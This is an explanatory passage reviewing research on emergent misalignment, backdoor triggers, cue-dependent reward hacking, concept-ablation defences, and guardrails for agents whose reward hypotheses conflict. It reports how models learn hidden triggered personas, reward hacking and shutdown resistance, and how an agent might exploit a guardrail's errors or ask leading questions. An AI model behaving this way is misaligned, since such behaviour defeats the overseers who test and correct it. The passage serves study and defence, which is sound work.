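*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six such datasets in the December paper, including one of city names. The side effects ranged from personas of particular eras to a pro-Israel slant. They didn't always reappear when Betley and colleagues repeated the training, so a model can learn different lessons from the same data on different runs.

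In another experiment from the paper, the researchers trained a backdoor into a model using 90 examples of a persona, all containing a trigger. The model sometimes showed the persona without the trigger. When they added 3,000 ordinary examples that the model had written, the persona appeared only with the trigger. The first 90 examples fit both "always be this character" and "be this character when the trigger appears", and the added examples ruled out the first.

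### Lessons that depend on a cue

Mixing in ordinary data, a natural remedy for emergent misalignment, can suppress it on standard tests while leaving it in place for other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0% for that model and to 22.3% for a model whose training data contained only 20% insecure code.

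The same pattern appeared with recipes. One set of training data consisted of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It had learned something between "poison fish dishes" and "harm users", roughly "harm users when the subject is the sea".

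In these experiments, the harmful data alone would have caused misalignment, and the ordinary data confined the misalignment to certain contexts. By contrast, Clarke and colleagues found a case where unusual examples have little effect until someone adds clean ones.

In their simplest demonstration, they took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on images of 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7". The data also included normal images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Two rules fit these labels: "these five shapes are now sevens" and "a patch in this corner means seven". To find out which rule the network had learned, they put the patch on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network called only 9.8% of them sevens, so it had mostly learned the rule about shapes.

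Next, they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. The rule about shapes no longer fit the data, and the network now classified 60.5% of the patched test images as sevens. Adding the same number of normal images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, because those images fit both rules.

Language models behaved similarly. In a variation on the bird experiment, the training data gave old bird names only to a user called Michael, and clean examples gave modern names to other users. Another test used examples of *reward hacking*, in which an assistant meets the literal terms of a grading rule instead of doing the task well. These examples came with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that openly requests the bad behaviour. Developers hope the model will then connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. The table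 shows how often each model displayed the unwanted behaviour.

| Experiment | Cue | Cue present, unusual examples only | Cue present, clean examples added | Cue absent, clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | White patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |
| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | Inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

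The effect in the last row is smaller than the others, and the untrained model already gave 4.3% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. But this effect matters more for safety, because someone who tested the reward-hacking examples separately would have found almost nothing wrong with them.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. The unusual examples always contain both the task and the cue, so the data can't show which of them goes with the unwanted trait. Training favours small changes to the model, and a change tied to the task is smaller, because the task is a much stronger signal than a single name. Let *p* be the number of unusual examples and *n* the number of clean ones. Let *q* measure how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share of the trait that appears in response to the cue alone is then

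L = 1 / (1 + c/*p* + c/(a + *qn*))

where a and c represent training's resistance to tying the trait to the task and to the cue, and c is much larger than a. With 5,000 unusual examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

These figures are close to the results of one experiment. The unusual examples were lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. Training on 5,000 such lists never made the model answer in German. With 100,000 ordinary lists added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the cue. However, the regression model doesn't explain why a large enough number of unusual examples sometimes works without clean data. Clarke and colleagues also used only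 two small language models and data they had built for the purpose.

A lesson learned under a particular prompt doesn't always stay confined to it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the lesson spreads further if the model already behaves under that prompt much as it does by default. In one case, this similarity reduced the gap in reward hacking between the training context and other contexts from 34.6 points to 2.0.

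### Removing a concept during training

Contrasting examples change which lessons fit the data. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the data alone and makes one of the lessons harder to learn. It needs no examples from the new setting, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concept. It works in four steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's internal activity. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The other uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.
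2. Have a person examine the candidates and pick out those that represent an unintended concept, such as malice.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original data while removing those directions from its activity. If *u* is a direction of length 1 and *h* is the activity, the model continues with *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*, which has no component along *u*.
4. Stop removing the directions and test the model on new prompts.

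During training, the model can't reduce its errors by using the concept of malice, so it has to fit the insecure code in some other way. This is like training the pet classifier on black-and-white outlines, so that it can't use fur colour.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare the results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. GRASP is their own method. The narrow task was still to write insecure code, so a high score in the last column means the model kept the narrow lesson. Before fine-tuning, it scored 39.9%.

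| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The PCA version removed most of the misalignment and kept about 83% of the narrow skill the model had gained. The SAE version kept slightly more of the skill but also more than half of the misalignment. These misalignment rates leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the rate for ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%, so the measured rate depends heavily on whether incoherent answers are included.

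Removing a concept can also prevent a model from learning the lesson the developers wanted. Nadaf extracted a small set of "reckless versus careful" directions from a model before fine-tuning, then removed them while training it on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of being reckless, in which case the two lessons share a concept that can't be removed from only one of them. Both scores also come from the same ratings of alignment, so a general improvement would lower both.

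*BLOCK-EM* (2026) may avoid this by penalising changes to selected features during training instead of deleting them. Its best configuration cut misalignment by 95% across six fields and improved performance on the narrow task.

A direction found with one dataset may also not suit another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that misalignment increased when a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code was removed from a model trained on bad medical advice. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. A library of known bad directions would therefore be an unreliable defence against new data.

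A more basic limit is that a person has to recognise the concept first. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, so nobody would have thought to label "malice" before training a model to write code. GRASP is designed to work without labels. It fine-tunes a model normally, finds the strongest single direction in the resulting change to the weights, and then trains again from the start while blocking changes along that direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that this direction approximates the unwanted lesson if that lesson is uniform across the examples and dominates the change, while the wanted task is varied. Insecure code plausibly meets these conditions, since the examples can contain many kinds of security flaw but only one malicious attitude. If the wanted lesson were the more uniform one, the method could block it instead, so a person would still need to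 check what the direction represents.

### Listing the lessons before deployment

Reading the data is the simplest way to look for rival lessons, but people aren't good at it. Ye and colleagues generated 6,575 small datasets, many of which looked like ordinary training data but produced side effects such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of them and choose the side effect from a list of eight. The researchers named a behaviour that the data produced in 63% of cases. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets produced several of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often chose "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two thirds of the datasets.

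Choosing from eight options is also much easier than thinking of the right one unprompted. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether forecasters could predict, before training, if a dataset would increase a particular failure such as deception or flattery. Leading language models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. A system that combined a model's reading of the data with past rates for each failure reached 0.801. It relied mostly on how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour in general. Someone still had to name the 16 failures in advance, and the list did not include behaving as if it were the 19th century.

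After training, developers can compare the model's internal features with those it had before. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and tested what happened when they strengthened or weakened each one. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment, and the most influential represented a "toxic persona". Its activity sometimes rose before ordinary tests detected any misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four other models, including some for sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

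This is probably the best way to find a lesson nobody has thought of, because a developer can rank the features without guessing what changed. But Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They chose prompts likely to bring it out and kept the features that affected it. Without that knowledge, a developer would have a long list of altered features and no way to test which ones matter. A feature tied to a cue might not appear on the list if none of the prompts contained the cue.

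Developers could also train several variants and look for prompts on which they disagree. Ordinary variants would probably disagree too little, because they would tend to learn the same blend of lessons, like the ensemble copies that all used the easy feature. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that narrow and broad learning rise together along nearly the same line across model families, sizes and common training settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that fit the data as well while staying better aligned.

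*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that a model can learn the narrow lesson without the unsafe broad one if fine-tuning updates only its last three layers. Developers could compare this model with an ordinarily fine-tuned one on unlabelled prompts, much as DivDis compares two heads, and have a person read the answers that differ most. They would need to compare individual behaviours as well as an overall score, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways.

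This comparison could still miss misalignment that its prompts don't trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' models would have passed on any set of questions without code or fish. But the prompts may not need to contain the exact cue. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with one that resembled it but didn't mention reward hacking, 9.5% of the answers were still misaligned, compared with 15.7% for the original. Developers who know what they trained on could therefore ask each test question twice, once plainly and once in the style of the training data.

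## An agent in unfamiliar terrain: acting while hypotheses conflict

Developers can take their time comparing a language model's answers before release, but an agent that meets something new while working can't, because even doing nothing has consequences. It needs a rule for choosing an action while its hypotheses about the goal still conflict. It could average the hypotheses, prepare for the worst of them, refuse to act or ask a person, but each of these rules fails in some situations.

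### A reward written for a world without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so the reward she writes doesn't penalise lava. If the robot later finds lava between itself and the target, and takes her reward literally, it will drive into the lava.

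Their remedy is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own standards, in the world they had in mind. The robot can then work backwards from the written reward to the rewards Alice might have meant:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote for the different kinds of terrain, and w is a candidate for the weights she meant. The list φ̃ gives how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows w̃ in the training world, so w·φ̃ is that behaviour's score under w. The number β is higher for a more careful designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate isn't judged more likely just because it gives all behaviour high scores.

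Suppose the robot's training route crosses eight squares of dirt and ends at the target. Its score is the weight on the target, plus eight times the weight on dirt, plus zero times the weight on lava. The weight on lava drops out of both the score and Z(w), because no possible route in the training world crosses lava. Training therefore leaves the robot's assumptions about lava unchanged. As a result, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on a 2017 conference, rewards that avoid lava, ignore it or seek it all count as equally likely.

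According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot needs to know the reward Alice wrote, the other rewards she could have written, and how it would behave under each of them to do this calculation. Z(w) also takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards, and the other treats the robot's training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it herself β times.

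### The average and the worst case

Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The robot can reach the target in four steps by crossing one square of lava, or in eight steps by going around. It has two equally likely candidate rewards, one that subtracts 20 points for crossing the lava and one that adds 20.

| Route | Lava costs 20 | Lava earns 20 | Average | Worst case |
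|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Around the lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, while one that maximises the worst-case reward goes around. The lava route's average score is 6, the same as it would score if lava made no difference, so the averaging robot behaves as though it had never considered whether lava matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average over many rewards is the same as planning for a single average reward, which discards the uncertainty the robot calculated.

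Averaging candidate rewards works better when one plan can satisfy both. The CoinRun agent that averaged two rewards got more coins than the standard agent, presumably because it could often collect the coin and still reach the right-hand end of the level.

The worst-case rule also has a weakness, because rewards have no natural zero and the rule's choice can depend on where the zero is set. If the robot measures each route against the route around the lava, that route scores 0 under both candidates and the lava route scores −16 or 24, so the robot still goes around. If it measures against the lava route instead, the lava route scores 0 and the other scores 16 or −24, so the robot drives into the lava. Changing the baseline adds a constant to each candidate's scores, which reverses the worst-case choice here but never changes which option has the best average.

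Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. With the robot's starting position as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using typical behaviour in the training world as the reference worked best in their tests, which they attributed to the test maps being so similar to the training maps. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately for each step than for a whole route. The robot has only a limited sample of candidate rewards, which is more likely to include one that penalises lava and another that penalises some other hazard than a single one that penalises both.

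### What happened in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of terrain squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but lava covered 5% of the squares on the test maps. They counted the runs in which the robot entered any lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain, and a cautious robot reliably avoided it. Another version gave the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Alice's reward could have referred to either sensor, much as the label in HappyFaces could refer to the face or the caption. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava if the lava was closer than the real target. The cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

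The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each square gave the robot 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. This reward gave lava an arbitrary value. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one, because many rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the training map equally well. Every method did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target squares, which labelled some lava squares as the target.

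So the method detects a conflict and responds to it in one calculation, without needing a concept of lava. But it doesn't distinguish bad surprises from good ones. If the lava in the table were an unexpected pot of gold, the numbers would be the same and the robot would go around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as seeking states where the candidate rewards vary little, a standard by which gold is also as bad as lava. The robot would also treat a harmless patch of clover as dangerous unless its prior already favoured ignoring clover, because the method has no equivalent of Armstrong's natural refactorings.

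The robot also needs candidate rewards close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features. If the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would express what Alice wants. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using the method well.

### Four alarm signs in a brain-like agent

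Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed along the lines of the human brain, has considered the same problem for a more capable agent. His imagined agent has a large learned model of the world, which it uses to think of plans. A set of learned *assessors* scores each plan, with one assessor for whether the plan is honest, another for whether anyone gets hurt, another for whether it will lead to a better solar cell, and so on. The agent combines the scores to decide whether to go ahead. Byrnes suggests four signs that its preferences are breaking down:

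- An assessor gives a wide range of possible scores instead of a narrow one.
- Assessors diverge in new and unexpected ways.
- The agent's reward predictions turn out too low, then too high, then too low again as it attends to different aspects of one plan. An agent planning to comfort a patient by withholding a diagnosis might do this as it considers the comfort and then the omission.
- The world-model settles into a state that it would have considered very improbable beforehand.

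Byrnes offers no experiments to support these proposals. Similar signals have had mixed results in simpler systems. If an assessor is confidently wrong, as networks that learn a shortcut often are, it won't produce a wide range of scores. An improbable state, like the golden spheres in the rube factory, may be new without creating any conflict.

Divergence between assessors looks more promising, because the assessors learn from different labels, while the copies in an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same ones. But if every honest plan in training was also harmless, two assessors could have learned the same feature under different names, and then they wouldn't diverge. The flipping reward predictions have no close equivalent among the methods tested so far. They might reveal a conflict within a single agent, if it considers both aspects of the plan before acting.

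Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect such cases, since it only has to recognise that something is wrong. Deciding what to do next requires knowing what is wrong and what people would want instead. He illustrates this difficulty with an agent that aims for "human flourishing". No existing fact settles what that phrase should mean in a future with brain-computer hybrids, so the agent cannot check its answer.

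### Refusing to act, and asking

The simplest response is to reject any plan that sets off the alarm. If every useful plan seems uncertain, the agent does nothing. Byrnes considers this a fairly safe way to fail, unless the agent is flying a burning airplane, and a hesitant agent could still do valuable work such as designing better solar cells. He worries more that if the agent never got anything done, its programmers would probably make the alarm less sensitive until it did, and nobody would know whether the remaining caution was enough. The alarm's sensitivity would then depend on how much work people wanted from the agent rather than on how dangerous its mistakes could be.

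An agent whose hypotheses conflict could stop and ask. In one version, a monitor shuts the agent down and gives the programmers a record of its internal activity. They work out what plan it was considering and assign the plan a value. This is easy when they can look at a picture, as in CoinRun, but a plan inside a large world-model may not have one. Current tools for translating a network's activity into text capture general themes better than details, and the right value may depend on a detail.

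Byrnes also considers training the agent to want to seek clarification, as a good assistant does. It could then use all of its abilities to explain the problem, and learn when people like to be consulted. But "ask when you're unsure" is also a learned concept, and it can fail in new situations like any other. The supervisor might be drunk, confused or dead, or the agent might ask a leading question that gets the answer it already favours. Because this safeguard is one of the agent's goals, it may miss mistakes in those goals that a separate monitor could catch.

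Researchers disagree about how serious this is. They call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. On AXRP, Armstrong described corrigibility as an extrapolation of the concept of a well-intentioned assistant. Paul Christiano has argued that a roughly helpful agent would want to become more helpful, and would therefore correct its own errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful agents to care mainly about outcomes, which he thinks is incompatible with accepting correction. Byrnes rejects both arguments. He thinks an agent could care about both outcomes and being helpful, but he leans towards pessimism and doubts that it would notice a gradual change in its idea of what people want or in its inclination to check itself.

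### When the hypotheses are opposites

Caution requires at least one option that is acceptable under every hypothesis. The lava robot had one, because it could go around the lava. Filan's two hypotheses about his bank balance leave no such option once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, because they then become opposites.

Suppose the blockchain has reached that length and an agent is deciding whether to deposit his salary of $3,000. The deposit is a gain of 3,000 under one hypothesis and a loss of 3,000 under the other. An agent that averages the two is indifferent, while one that prepares for the worst, with the present balance as its reference point, will neither deposit nor withdraw money.

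Armstrong accepted that cautious combination fails for values that are true opposites, but he thought these were unusual. People tend to value each additional unit of a good thing less than the one before, which makes most values easier to combine. He suggested adding the logarithms of the candidate values. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between art and medicine. An even split scores ln 5 + ln 5 ≈ 3.2, and a split of nine to one scores ln 9 + ln 1 ≈ 2.2. Giving nothing to one of them scores minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. The agent therefore never abandons either, even if nobody can say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth. Armstrong added that human flourishing combines easily even with a goal as odd as making paperclips, because a world can have more of both, but that it can't be combined in this way with a goal that values suffering.

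For true opposites, he answers that an agent should ignore a reversal if nothing in the person's behaviour suggests it. That seems right for bank balances, but it doesn't help the lava robot. Alice never said or did anything about lava, so the robot has no more evidence that she dislikes it than that she likes it. If the only way to the target led through lava, the robot would need other information, such as general knowledge of what heat does to machines.

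### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give the worst-case rule a mathematical guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. The member with the right theory may be outvoted on whether an action is harmful, but the true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest probability any member predicts.

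A committee of every conceivable theory would block almost every action, so Bengio and colleagues keep only the plausible ones. They start with a possibly infinite list of theories and assume it includes the true one. Each theory assigns a probability to the observations so far and to harm from any proposed action. Each also has a prior probability, which the system updates as observations arrive.

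Their main result works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by their updated probability.
2. Choose a number α between 0 and 1. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. For a proposed action, find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
4. Block the action if this figure exceeds a chosen limit.

Let δ be the risk of failure you are willing to accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the figure from step 3 is never below the true probability of harm for any action, even if the source of the data changes.

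The proof depends on how far the true theory's probability can fall. Misleading observations can lower it for a while, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never drops that far, it stays above α, and since the total in step 2 can't exceed 1, the true theory always stays in the set.

In the following example, α is 0.05 and the limit on harm is 10%.

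| Theory | Probability of the theory | Share of the running total | Kept? | Harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 50% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 90% |

The probability-weighted average prediction is 7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. Theory C is still plausible, so the bound is 50% and the cautious guardrail blocks the action. But with α at 0.05, even a 90% guarantee would require the true theory to have had a prior probability above one half. If its prior was one in a million, the same guarantee would need α below one in ten million, and the set of plausible theories could then include many that predict danger everywhere.

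Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for data drawn independently from one fixed source. After enough observations, you can multiply each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, pick the theory with the largest product, and use its prediction as the bound on harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. It also requires every theory to predict different observations, which excludes the central case of splintering, where theories agree on all the data but disagree about what it means.

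The main result allows such ties. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which "harm" means that harm occurred and another in which it means that the system recorded harm. While the recording works properly, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so their relative probabilities never change. With a small enough α, both very probably stay in the set. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt without settling which meaning is right. The same ambiguity arises in wireheading and the vault, but here the agent can act safely despite it, provided someone has put both theories on the list.

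### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were either present or absent, and its average payout was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists served as a theory, and the agent learned about the right one from its payouts. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so seeking high payouts conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns.

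They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Byrnes worried about this trade-off, and α is the setting that impatient programmers would change.

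The theorem covers only the smallest, most cautious values of α in that range. Each list had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for safer actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

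One guardrail used the true theory but was still unsafe because its limit was too loose. It allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%. An agent that acts many times therefore needs a much stricter limit on each action than on the whole task.

Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method outside a toy problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Calculating the probabilities exactly is impractical for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. An agent might then learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors.

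### From a bound to a guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that would do this estimating. It would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals, and one use would be checking other AIs' actions. It would keep all the plausible explanations instead of settling on one, as ordinary training can, and would favor shorter explanations by halving the prior for every extra bit needed to describe them. This weighting would count against arbitrary reversals like the one in Filan's example.

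The paper describes two tests for blocking actions, and they can give different results. The first averages over the possible interpretations of a safety rule and blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high. The second blocks an action if it would be harmful under at least one reasonable interpretation. Suppose one interpretation has a 5% probability and implies certain harm, while the rest imply none. With a 10% limit, the first test allows the action. The second blocks it if a 5% probability is enough for an interpretation to count as reasonable, and choosing that cut-off raises the same difficulty as choosing α.

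In the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models to serve as guardrails. Because these models learned by imitating people, the researchers want to train a predictor from scratch for more capable systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for such a predictor. Its training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", which is meant to prevent it from reporting what a person would say, as the human simulator does in the vault example. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

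Bengio and colleagues' central theorem puts an upper limit of C × R on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but don't measure them.

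This work is still theoretical. The 2026 paper states what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

The theorem is also about hidden goals, which are a different danger from unfamiliar terrain. It measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data, and the paper leaves open whether those data are enough to recognise a given hazard. If they contained nothing about lava or anything like it, even a perfectly honest predictor could only report what its prior implied. The guardrail, which uses a single averaged probability, could then still let the robot drive into the lava.
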